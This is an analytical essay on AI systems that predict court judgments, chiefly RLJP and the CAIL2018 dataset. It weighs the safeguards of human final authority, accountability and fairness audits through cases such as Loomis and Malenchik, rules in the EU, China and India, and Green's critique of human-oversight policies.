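# Human final authority, accountability and fairness audits when AI predicts court judgments

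## Judgment prediction and the three safeguards

Legal judgment prediction is the use of software to forecast what a court will decide from a written description of the case. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with text, but the idea is older than the software. In 1957 Fred Kort gave numerical values to the facts that seemed to have influenced the justices in decided US Supreme Court cases, and used those values to predict the remaining cases. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, describes that study and many that followed it. Eliot notes that the term can mean predicting only the outcome or, more broadly, predicting any choice a judge makes along the way.

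The literature review in *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) shows that most technical work keeps to the narrow sense. One system it covers predicted, with about 79% accuracy, whether a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Much of the field now works on Chinese criminal cases, where the outcome consists of the article of law that applies, the charge, and the prison term.

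An invented theft case shows how judgment prediction works. A man of 24 takes an electric scooter worth 3,200 yuan from outside a supermarket and sells it that evening for 900. The police find him two days later. He confesses, and his family repays the owner. The software receives only that description, as plain text. It returns the relevant law (Article 264 of China's Criminal Law, which covers theft), the charge (theft) and a prison term of, say, seven months.

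The three outputs depend on one another, because the article limits the possible charges, and the article and charge together limit the sentence. Small changes in the facts can change all three. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a defendant who borrows the victim's phone and runs off with it. Whether that is theft or fraud depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone. If the man with the scooter had asked its owner for a test ride and never come back, the description of the facts would differ by one line, and the court would have to consider fraud.

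### Learning from past judgments

Most of these systems learn from examples that pair the facts of a decided case with the court's decision. That decision is the label, the answer the model should reproduce.

The standard Chinese dataset for judgment prediction is CAIL2018, named after the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, a public website of the Supreme People's Court. They kept only the judgments, used each one's statement of facts as the input, and extracted the law article, charge and prison term from the result as labels. One entry, for a defendant named Hu, is labeled Article 234, intentional injury, 12 months. They dropped cases with several defendants, which are much harder to predict, and charges that appeared fewer than 30 times, leaving 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges.

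A contest on this data drew 601 teams. Its organizers, Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), included a researcher from the Supreme People's Court. Their paper, *Overview of CAIL2018*, describes the field's aim as to "train a machine judge", then in the next sentence presents the same system as a reference for lawyers and judges. These aims are rather different, and much of the argument over safeguards is about whether a system meant as a reference can be kept from effectively deciding cases.

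The labels record what courts did, which may not be what they should have done. Suppose judges in a province had for years given migrant workers longer terms than locals for the same theft, and the case descriptions hinted at who was a migrant. A model that learned this disparity would score better than one that did not, because nothing in the data marks those sentences as mistakes.

The charges are also unevenly spread. The ten most common cover 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest 0.12%. One simple model that Xiao and colleagues tested got 97.6% of charges right overall, but the share of cases it correctly identified for each charge averaged 21.4% when every charge counted equally. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the model works for someone accused of an unusual offence.

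### RLJP

*RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), short for rule-enhanced legal judgment prediction, is a useful example of current work because it pairs strong results with an explicit statement of the safeguards. Zhang, Tian and colleagues argue that earlier systems match a new case to old ones by similar wording, which is a poor guide to legal reasoning. They therefore had a large language model write the reasoning down as rules.

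For each possible answer, such as theft under a given article, the language model reads the legal provision and three past cases that ended in that answer. It picks out the facts that seem to have caused the result: who the offender and victim were, when and where the crime took place, what the offender did, the consequences, and the offender's state of mind. It then writes these facts as a rule in first-order logic, a formal notation for claims such as "for every person x, if x did this and that, then a given conclusion follows". A rule for theft might require that x took an object, that the object belonged to someone else, that the owner did not hand it over, and that x meant to keep it.

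Such first drafts are crude, so the system refines them on cases that are easy to confuse. It collects cases with the answer in question and the most similar cases with a different answer. The language model uses the current rule to judge, yes or no, whether each case fits the answer, and the rule's score is the share of cases it judges correctly. The model then reviews its correct and incorrect reasoning, keeps the parts of the rule that worked and rewrites the parts that did not. The process repeats from the best-scoring version until a rule reaches a set score or the system runs out of attempts.

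When a new case arrives, a much smaller language model called BERT proposes the ten most likely answers. The large model checks the facts against the rule for each answer and chooses one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a subset of CAIL2018 with 82,138 cases and 42 charges. They also removed the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of charges and prison terms that each version predicted correctly.

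| Version | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLJP | 96.00% | 54.72% |
| No refinement of the rules | 83.13% | 39.74% |
| No rules | 82.43% | 28.05% |
| No shortlist from the small model | 45.64% | 17.45% |
| BERT alone | 89.10% | 40.00% |

BERT alone predicts charges well, and the large model does badly without its shortlist. Removing the rules lowers RLJP's score by nearly fourteen points on charges and nearly twenty-seven on prison terms. RLJP's lead over BERT alone is smaller, at about seven points on charges and nearly fifteen on prison terms.

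The prison-term figure measures how often RLJP chose the right one of ten sentence-length classes, not the right number of months. Even on this easier test, it disagreed with the court in about 45 cases out of 100. On CJO22, a set of 1,698 later cases, it chose the right class 48.50% of the time. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced that set, using cases that its language models could not have been trained on. On the longest 5% of the CAIL2018 cases, which contain the most detail, RLJP got 35.14% right.

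Zhang and colleagues suggest that sentencing involves more complex factors than choosing the charge does, and depends more on the judge's own opinion. Zhong and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, giving the defendant's age and the sum of money involved as examples of factors that a judge weighs but a machine struggles to extract.

Newer systems still have this problem, though their scores are not comparable with RLJP's or with each other's. Yang and colleagues report 79.4% on charges and 22.1% on prison terms, using 1,000 cases drawn evenly across charges so that rare offences count as much as common ones. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.76% on prison terms for another version of CAIL2018 and 45.68% for judgments from 2025. Both teams trained fairly small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the strongest current models might score higher. There are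 also doubts about whether any such test shows how well a model would predict a judgment that no court has yet made.

### The safeguards as written

Zhang and colleagues close with a short paragraph headed "Ethical Consideration", in which they write that deployment requires "rigorous ethical safeguards". They name three.

The first safeguard is human final authority, the rule that a judge, not the software, makes the binding decision. They write that judges must keep this authority "to mitigate risks from data biases or model errors". This is a practical reason, and it depends on judges noticing and correcting the errors.

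Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the legal consequences if it is wrong. They ask for clear protocols under which legal responsibility stays with "human practitioners, not AI systems", but the purpose they give only restates this safeguard. John, Aiswarya and Panachakel (2025) give a reason for it in *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary*: if AI replaces human judgment entirely, there may be nobody left who is responsible for the decision.

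They also want "ongoing fairness audits", which test whether a tool or the decisions people make with it treat groups differently without legal justification. The stated aim is to prevent discriminatory outcomes against demographic minorities. An audit alone can only detect such outcomes, so preventing them also requires somebody with the power to change or withdraw the tool.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any of the three safeguards. No judge saw an RLJP prediction in their experiments, so they have no evidence on whether judges would catch its errors. They also report no results by demographic group and describe no accountability protocol. It would be unfair to single them out, because their paper is about prediction and related papers have the same gaps. Liao and colleagues hold that human judges must remain "the final safeguard", and Yang and colleagues ask for bias assessment and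 "meaningful human oversight", but neither team ran a trial with judges.

The same safeguards carry more weight in official policy. The fullest version is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which binds courts across China. It bars AI from deciding in place of the judge in any case, however far the technology advances. It also allows AI results to be used only for reference, holds the decision-maker accountable, and requires AI products to be free from discrimination. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated to the National People's Congress in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

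European texts also emphasize the judge's role. Under Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Under the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts, its outputs are never binding and access to a human judge is guaranteed.

### What the safeguards leave open

It is easy to agree on the wording of human final authority partly because the wording settles so little. In the case of the man with the scooter, one judge might read the file, decide on a sentence, and only then open the prediction. Another might open the prediction first, see "theft, seven months", skim the facts and sign. Both would have made the binding decision, so both would satisfy human final authority as Zhang and colleagues state it. Neither they nor the Supreme People's Court specify how much review counts as deciding, and a set amount would be hard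 to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

The second judge may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, similarly describes it as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. The article requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to remain aware of this tendency. This is a weak requirement, since a judge can know about automation bias and still skim the file.

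Agreement with the tool is not enough to show the bias. If seven months is the right sentence, a judge who skims the case and a judge who reads it carefully will both impose it, and the record will look the same. The difference shows up only when the tool is wrong. RLJP's scores suggest that the bias could vary between parts of a judgment, though this is speculation until someone observes judges at work. A judge who checked its prison terms would often disagree with them and might stay alert. Its charges match the court's in 96 cases out of 100, so a judge could go a long time without meeting an error and stop looking for one.

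The accountability safeguard also has gaps. "Human practitioners" could mean the judge, but it could also cover a prosecutor who relied on the prediction in recommending a sentence, or a defence lawyer. In China, defence lawyers already use tools such as Fa Xiaotao to predict outcomes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, so a client might plead guilty because of a bad forecast. The Supreme People's Court does name the decision-maker, but that leaves open whether the judge answers to an appeal court, a disciplinary body, or the defendant in a claim for damages. It is also unclear whether the judge answers for a wrong sentence, for following advice that a careful reader would have rejected, or for rejecting advice that turns out to have been right. If judges expect blame only for the last of these, they have a reason to follow the software, and a rule meant to keep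 them responsible would encourage them to defer to it.

Zhang and colleagues leave almost all the details of the audits unspecified. They mention "demographic minorities" without naming any, and a tool could treat ethnic groups alike and still be harsher on migrants or the poor. The auditor has to choose a measure, such as whether the predictions are right equally often for each group, whether the errors fall equally on each, or whether changing only the defendant's ethnicity changes the output. These measures can give different answers. Somebody also has to decide whether the developer, the court or an outsider does the audit, and whether it covers the predictions themselves or the judgments made after a judge has seen them. Zhang and colleagues also don't say what should happen after a bad result. If an audit finds longer predicted terms for one group, it protects that group only if something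 changes as a result.

### Predicted judgments and risk scores

Studies of judges who use predicted judgments in real cases would test the safeguards directly, but few exist. There is much more evidence on judges who use risk scores, which are easy to confuse with predicted judgments.

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The best-known tool is COMPAS, which some US courts use in decisions about bail or sentencing. According to John and colleagues, it measures the likelihood of reoffending using factors such as criminal history, age and employment status. RLJP instead predicts the court's decision. For the man with the scooter, it predicts seven months for theft. A risk score might put his chance of another arrest within two years at 30%, and the judge would still have to turn that into a decision.

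The two also differ in what counts as an error. If the court releases the man, anyone can later check whether the police arrested him again. Arrest records have their own biases, but they are at least separate from the decision the score was meant to inform. A predicted judgment can be checked only against another judge's judgment, so if the software faithfully reproduces an unjust sentence, the prediction counts as correct.

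The evidence on risk scores is still informative because the arrangement in the courtroom is the same. A tool gives the judge a number or a recommendation, the judge may override it, and the law treats the result as the judge's own. Studies of risk scores can show three things that human final authority depends on: how often judges override the tool, whether their overrides improve on it, and whether they override it more for some groups than for others.

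It is less certain how far the findings apply to predicted judgments. A predicted judgment might influence a judge more than a risk score does, because it leaves nothing more to work out. It might also influence a judge less, because judges choose charges and sentences every working day and should find it easier to spot a strange sentence than a strange probability of arrest. I know of no good reason to be confident in either direction.

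People differ mainly in what they expect judges to do with predicted judgments. Zhang and colleagues, the Supreme People's Court and the European rule-makers all accept AI as an aid to the judge, provided that safeguards of this kind hold. Others would keep predictions away from judges altogether, because they think a judge who has seen the likely answer can no longer decide the case afresh. Eliot records one form of this worry, that courts may choose an outcome merely because someone predicted it. A third group would give the machine more say, because they think judges who override a good tool tend to make its decisions worse.

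## The view that prediction may assist a judge if the safeguards hold

Most people who build or regulate court software hold this view. They accept that predictions contain errors, but think a judge can use a prediction without passing its errors on to the defendant if the judge makes the final decision, is accountable for it and uses an audited tool.

### Speed, consistency and what the judge adds

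The argument usually starts with workload. Indian courts have millions of pending cases, and Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) reports that judges are already trying out AI tools for legal research and for translating multilingual files. Someone who waits years for a hearing is harmed by the delay, even if the eventual judgment is excellent.

Judges also differ from one another, so the man with the scooter might get five months in one courtroom and eleven in the next for reasons that have nothing to do with him. A model trained on thousands of similar thefts can show both judges what sentences other courts have tended to give. Neither judge has to follow it, but the one who had eleven months in mind has a reason to ask what makes this theft worse than most.

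The judge, unlike the software, has seen the man and heard from the owner, and can ask why the man needed the money. The judge therefore has information that never reached the written description, and can also judge what the man deserves, which no collection of past sentences can settle. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections allows for this in its guidance on COMPAS, as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The department expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not pick up.

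This argument is weakest in relying on the prediction as a common reference point. If the courts that supplied the data were harsher on migrant workers, judges who move toward the prediction will become more consistent but no fairer. Defenders answer that audits exist to detect such bias, so their case depends on the audits as much as on the judge.

### INACIA at Brazil's audit court

The most concrete version of the workload argument concerns Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU, its Portuguese initials), which oversees how the federal government spends money. It issues rulings and can impose sanctions, but it is not a criminal court. When a complaint arrives, an auditor checks whether TCU should hear it, looks for evidence, applies the case law, and writes an "instruction" that proposes a ruling to the judges.

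*INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drafts the instruction with large language models and search engines. TCU commissioned the system, and some TCU staff co-wrote the paper. The system extracts the text of the filings, lists the allegations and requests, and checks whether the complaint is admissible, whether delay would cause harm, and whether the claim looks plausible. Then it recommends what the court should do. That recommendation is close to a predicted judgment, although INACIA relies on general language models and retrieved law and does not need training on TCU's past decisions.

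Pereira and colleagues estimate that a human review takes about 30 hours and costs about $1,750 before the case reaches the judges. INACIA needs under 20 minutes and $10. TCU handles about 2,000 such cases a year, so human review takes roughly 60,000 hours and $3.5 million annually. The researchers calculate that INACIA would pay for itself if it cut an auditor's time by 1%, or 18 minutes a case.

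The INACIA paper also endorses the safeguards. It says the system makes skilled auditors more productive but does not replace them, and that auditors "ultimately bear the responsibility" for what they recommend. The design is somewhat at odds with this, because the system runs from start to finish without human intervention, though a court could add manual checkpoints.

The cost comparison also needs care because it compares the price of a draft with the price of a finished review. The saving depends on how many of the 30 hours auditors still spend on checking. An auditor who redoes the whole analysis saves almost no time, while one who checks nothing has delegated the case. The benefit comes from the work that auditors skip because the draft seems reliable, which is also where errors will get through. Pereira and colleagues tested the quality of the drafts using language models as graders,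 whose marks correlated highly with those of humans, but such a test cannot show what auditors do when a draft is wrong.

### Malenchik and Loomis

American courts came to this view through risk scores. Anthony Malenchik, who was 20, pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had scored him with the LSI-R, a questionnaire that covers topics such as criminal record, work, family and companions. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category, and a second questionnaire suggested he was dependent on drugs or alcohol. The judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

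Malenchik appealed, arguing among other things that such scores are unreliable and discriminatory. The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). It held that scores may inform a sentence but not replace the judge's own evaluation. A judge may use them to decide whether to suspend part of a sentence, how to design probation or what treatment to order. A score is not an aggravating circumstance, meaning a fact that justifies a harsher sentence, and a judge may not use it to set the sentence's length. According to the LSI-R's manual, its makers "never designed" it to help establish "the just penalty". Within those limits, the justices deferred to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges".

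The justices upheld Malenchik's sentence because other evidence independently supported it. A footnote shows how hard it can be to tell how a score affected a judge's reasoning. The court reporter's transcript lacked punctuation, so the justices could not determine whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR" or had begun a new sentence about the score.

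The Wisconsin case was harder, because the judge had cited the score as a reason for ruling out probation. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

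A report prepared for the sentencing hearing included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that he was "identified, through the COMPAS assessment, as an individual who is at high risk", and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history on supervision, and the risk tools. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

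Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, in three ways. He could not check its accuracy, because the vendor kept its method secret. It described groups of offenders, while the law entitled him to an individual sentence. And it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments:

- **Accuracy.** Loomis could see the scores and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them.
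- **Individual sentence.** A score that decided the matter would raise a due process problem. A score that the judge weighs alongside other factors does not, because judges can use their discretion to discount it.
- **Sex.** Men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

Discretion carries most of the weight in this reasoning, so the justices tried to protect it. They barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Finally, every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and five cautions in writing:

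- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
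- The developer built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had seen the limits on prison and severity in the report, but none of the five cautions. The justices still upheld the sentence. They concluded that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight", because he had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The justices therefore relied on the judge's own account, after the fact, of what had influenced him.

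Two justices agreed with the result but had concerns. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and insisted that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked at oral argument how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet the court, which she wrote "needed all the help it could get," had refused a brief from the company that made the tool.

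It is unclear how much of this would carry over to predicted judgments. The reasoning about discretion applies to them easily, but the limits are harder to reconcile with them, because a predicted judgment includes the length of the sentence, which both courts said a score must not determine. A defender of prediction could reply that the Wisconsin justices set this limit because a risk score addresses only the danger of reoffending, while a sentence also serves to punish and deter. Past sentences reflect all of those aims, so a prediction learned from them might be a better fit. That seems a fair point, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

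### Rules in Europe, China and India

Lawmakers have since written the same view into general rules. The European Union's AI Act classes court tools as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A judgment predictor does the last of these almost by definition. The annex does not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments.

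Recital 61, which keeps the final decision with a human, guides the interpretation of the Act but imposes no duty. The binding provision is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the court, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. As public bodies, courts must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.

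None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

The Act can also exempt a listed tool from the high-risk category if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, after a human has completed the assessment, and does not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. A predictor might therefore qualify if the judge opens it only after settling on a sentence, but it would not if the judge opened it first. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals, which software that weighs a defendant's age and record may well do.

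China's 2022 opinion reserves decisions for judges and lets users decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018. One of its five principles is that users should stay in control of the tool, so a judge must be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result and need not follow it. However, an appendix sorts uses of AI by how much caution they require, and puts anticipating court decisions among those that need further scientific study before they are adopted. It calls for the most caution about profiling individuals in criminal cases.

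The most detailed rules are the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The court published them in June and took comments until 15 July, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November.

The draft makes each officer solely accountable for decisions made with AI's help. An officer may not excuse a plainly wrong decision by pointing to the tool's output, its opacity or its made-up facts. Officers must take reasonable care to verify an output before using it, unless they record in writing their reasons for not doing so. Audits must cover technical, legal and ethical questions, and their findings determine whether a court keeps the tool. The audits would take place in-house at least once a year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026).

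The drafters favour AI in general and set a presumption for adopting it responsibly. But they forbid courts to use it for "dispute-outcome prediction", and they ban risk scoring outright, including scores for bail and reoffending. A separate provision treats any AI output on a sentencing question as advisory and subject to the judge's independent evaluation. It is unclear which provision would govern a predicted prison term. The ban on predicting outcomes seems the more natural fit, and if it applies, India would accept AI as an assistant but reject the kind of assistance that RLJP offers.

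The table compares the six texts on the three safeguards.

| Text | Final authority | Responsibility | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Supreme Court, 2010 | The judge; scores may only inform the sentence | The judge must give reasons for the sentence | None ordered; the court found the tools reliable enough |
| Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016 | The judge; a score may not be decisive | The judge must explain what else supports the sentence | Authorities must monitor accuracy; no set method |
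| Council of Europe charter, 2018 | The user need not follow the tool | No rule on who answers for a wrong decision | Outside audits should be possible |
| Chinese opinion, 2022 | Judges only; AI results are for reference | The decision-maker | Ethics and compliance reviews; tools must not discriminate |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Humans, under a recital; overseers must be able to override | The court must appoint competent overseers; no rule on who answers for a wrong judgment | The provider checks its data for bias and assesses its own system; the court assesses effects on rights |
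| Supreme Court of India, 2026 draft | Judicial officers only | Solely the officer who used the tool | Periodic audits; findings decide whether the tool stays |

All six leave the decision with a person. They differ far more on what happens when that person is wrong, and none proposes a way to check whether judges notice a tool's mistakes.

### Green's objection

The best-known criticism of such rules, Green's (2022) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, focuses on that gap. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the type of oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The Malenchik and Loomis rulings are both in the discretion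 group.

Green argues that all three kinds fail in practice. A ban on solely automated decisions does little in courts, where a judge already signs every order, and any agency can escape it by adding a person to rubber-stamp the result. Discretion also does little good, because people tend to follow poor advice and depart from good advice. He cites evidence that American judges often override risk scores to detain people the tool would release, though this evidence comes from trials and court records that have their own complications.

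Green finds that none of the policies defines meaningful oversight. He extracts three elements of it from them and doubts each one. The first is that overseers can override the tool, which judges can already do. The second is that they understand the tool, but in several experiments explanations led people to trust a tool's wrong answers more. The third is that they do not rely on the tool too heavily, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

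He explains these failures with an idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial automation in 1983. Organizations adopt a tool because it does part of a job better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's second claim is that the requirement itself does harm, because it reassures the public about tools that should never have passed inspection and shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The officers had been careless, but they had not bought the software, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

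Loomis is Green's main legal example. He argues that if the justices doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, they should have kept it out of the courtroom until it improved, because a page of cautions only leaves judges with conflicting instructions. He also finds their reasoning circular, since they praised the score as a way to better sentences but approved it because it had not affected the sentence. A tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and judges can't reliably report whether it changed theirs, because people often don't notice that a tool has influenced them.

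Green takes a position between banning algorithms and letting them run alone. He proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, how much the decision depends on individual discretion, and how trustworthy the tool is. Where discretion matters a great deal, a human would decide alone by default, and the agency could use even a trustworthy tool only if rigorous research showed a benefit.

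The agency would then test people and the tool together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification. He models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

### What defenders can reply

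Green's argument draws mostly on risk scores, image matching and laboratory tasks. Bainbridge's problem arises when a tool is better at the task than the person checking it, as a risk score may well be. A judgment predictor cannot be better than judges in the same sense, because its labels are judges' own decisions, and it often fails to match them on prison terms. Checking a proposed sentence is also close to a judge's ordinary work. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that the tool's judgment is better than a judge's, which leaves speed and consistency as the reasons to use it.

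Defenders can also dispute Green's standard. He asks whether people reliably correct a tool's errors, and considerable evidence shows that they don't. But a judge who misses some of those errors may still decide better than the same judge working alone with too many files, and Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials do. For a defendant, the relevant question is whether the judge decides better with the tool than without it. Green would largely agree, since his tests are meant to measure this, but he places the burden of proof on the agency before the tool is used in anyone's case.

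The circularity in Loomis is less complete than he suggests. The law usually allows a range of sentences, and the same evidence can support five months or seven. A score could move the judge from one to the other while other factors still "independently" supported the result, so a tool can affect the sentence under the rule. Unfortunately, that makes things worse for the defendant, who may serve two extra months because of a score when the record shows a sentence that would stand without it.

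A stronger reply is that oversight can improve. Green concedes that this is an open empirical question, and singles out one promising technique, which is to prompt people to make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's suggestion. A court could easily adopt this by having the judge enter a provisional sentence before the software shows its prediction. The court would keep both on file, so auditors could see how often judges moved toward the prediction and for which defendants.

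Another measure on his list deserves more suspicion. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. If judges had to justify departing from the prediction but not following it, agreeing would be easier, especially on a busy day. Asking for reasons either way would avoid this, but would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Defenders may do best to accept Green's test and try to pass it. The test largely fits their view, since they already make the use of prediction conditional on safeguards that work. Among the texts in the table, India's draft comes closest to his first stage. It would require a technical and ethical impact assessment before a court approves any AI system, and would let the court order a trial in a controlled environment. The trial would cover accuracy, reliability, fairness, explainability, security and fit with court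 procedures, but the list leaves out whether judges catch the system's mistakes.

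## The view that judges should not be shown predicted judgments

Green would let a court use a prediction tool once rigorous research showed a benefit. On a stricter view, no study could justify using one, because the objection is to predicted judgments themselves, however accurate. Some people who hold this view don't want courts to show judges predictions at all. Others object mainly to machines replacing judges, so their arguments apply less directly to judges who only see a prediction.

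### A forecast is not a legal reason

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) state this view most plainly in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a survey that mostly criticizes how researchers test their systems. They write that judges should be independent, base their decisions on law and not defer to machines. They conclude, with Bex and Prakken (2021), that judges should not use prediction systems to decide cases. They also argue that judges should not use them to check whether a proposed decision matches the forecast.

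That last point rules out the compromise in which a judge enters a provisional sentence before seeing the prediction. It would also rule out the after-the-fact checks that the EU's AI Act may exempt from its high-risk category.

Medvedeva and McBride state this conclusion in a few lines, and the reasoning can be filled in as follows. A judge may sentence the man with the scooter only on legal grounds, such as the value of the scooter, his confession and his family's repayment. The predicted seven months adds no fact about him and no rule of law, only a summary of what courts have tended to do in cases with similar descriptions. If the judge had five months in mind and moves to seven because of the prediction, the extra two months rest on something that is not a ground for sentencing. If the judge stays at five, the prediction made no difference.

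The difficulty with this view is that judges regularly look at what other courts do, and sometimes the law requires it. When sentencing, US federal judges must consider the need to avoid unwarranted sentence disparities between defendants with similar records and conduct. The US Sentencing Commission's online tool for judges, JSIN, gives the average and median sentences of past offenders with the same guideline, offence level and criminal history. For these judges, the usual sentence is a legal reason to impose a similar one, though the particulars of a case can outweigh it.

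This reply seriously weakens the argument, at least on sentence length. The objection still applies to predictions whose basis nobody can see. JSIN's averages come with a stated comparison group, so a defence lawyer can argue that the client does not belong in it. BERT would predict "seven months" from patterns in the wording and give no list of cases, so the lawyer would have nothing to challenge. RLJP falls in between, because it checks the facts against written rules.

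Sentencing guidelines are less like predicted judgments than statistics are. An official body writes guidelines in public, under powers that a legislature gave it, whereas nobody enacted the patterns in a model. An appeal court can also correct a judge who misreads the guidelines.

Medvedeva and McBride also mention that such checks might be compulsory, and their worry about independence is strongest here. Once a court can see which judges depart from the forecast, a supervisor can ask those judges to explain themselves. A judge who expects to be asked is under pressure even if every prediction is marked "for reference only".

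### A judgment is not a diagnosis

Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, warn against treating prediction like cancer detection, with a breach of law as a tumour "that is either there or not". They argue that the legal system is a human construct and that judges have a role in it that can "shift the truth". A doctor who misreads a scan can find out from a biopsy, but there is no equivalent test for a sentence.

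Showing a judge a prediction in a live case can make the prediction correct. If the software predicts seven months and the judge adopts that figure, the prediction counts as a success. If a court measured accuracy this way, the tool's score would rise as judges deferred more, even if the tool had not changed.

Their experiments used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of real instances it finds. Standard models scored about 75 at predicting which rights the court would find violated. At predicting which claims the court would reject, the best of them scored about 10, slightly below the 11 for random guessing. A redesigned model, which also learned to predict what the applicant's lawyer would claim, scored 24 on rejected claims.

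The researchers suspect that judges mostly reject a claim by distinguishing it, or identifying how it differs from earlier cases. In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, religious parents who had caned their children complained when the state put the children in foster care. An earlier case with similar facts had also involved religion and alleged violence at home, and the court had found a violation. A human lawyer can see fairly easily that Germany was protecting the children from their parents. The best standard models got the case wrong and the redesigned one got it right, though the researchers deny that it had learned anything about law. These models were small, and a current one would probably detect the difference, so the comparison with a tumour is the argument more likely to last.

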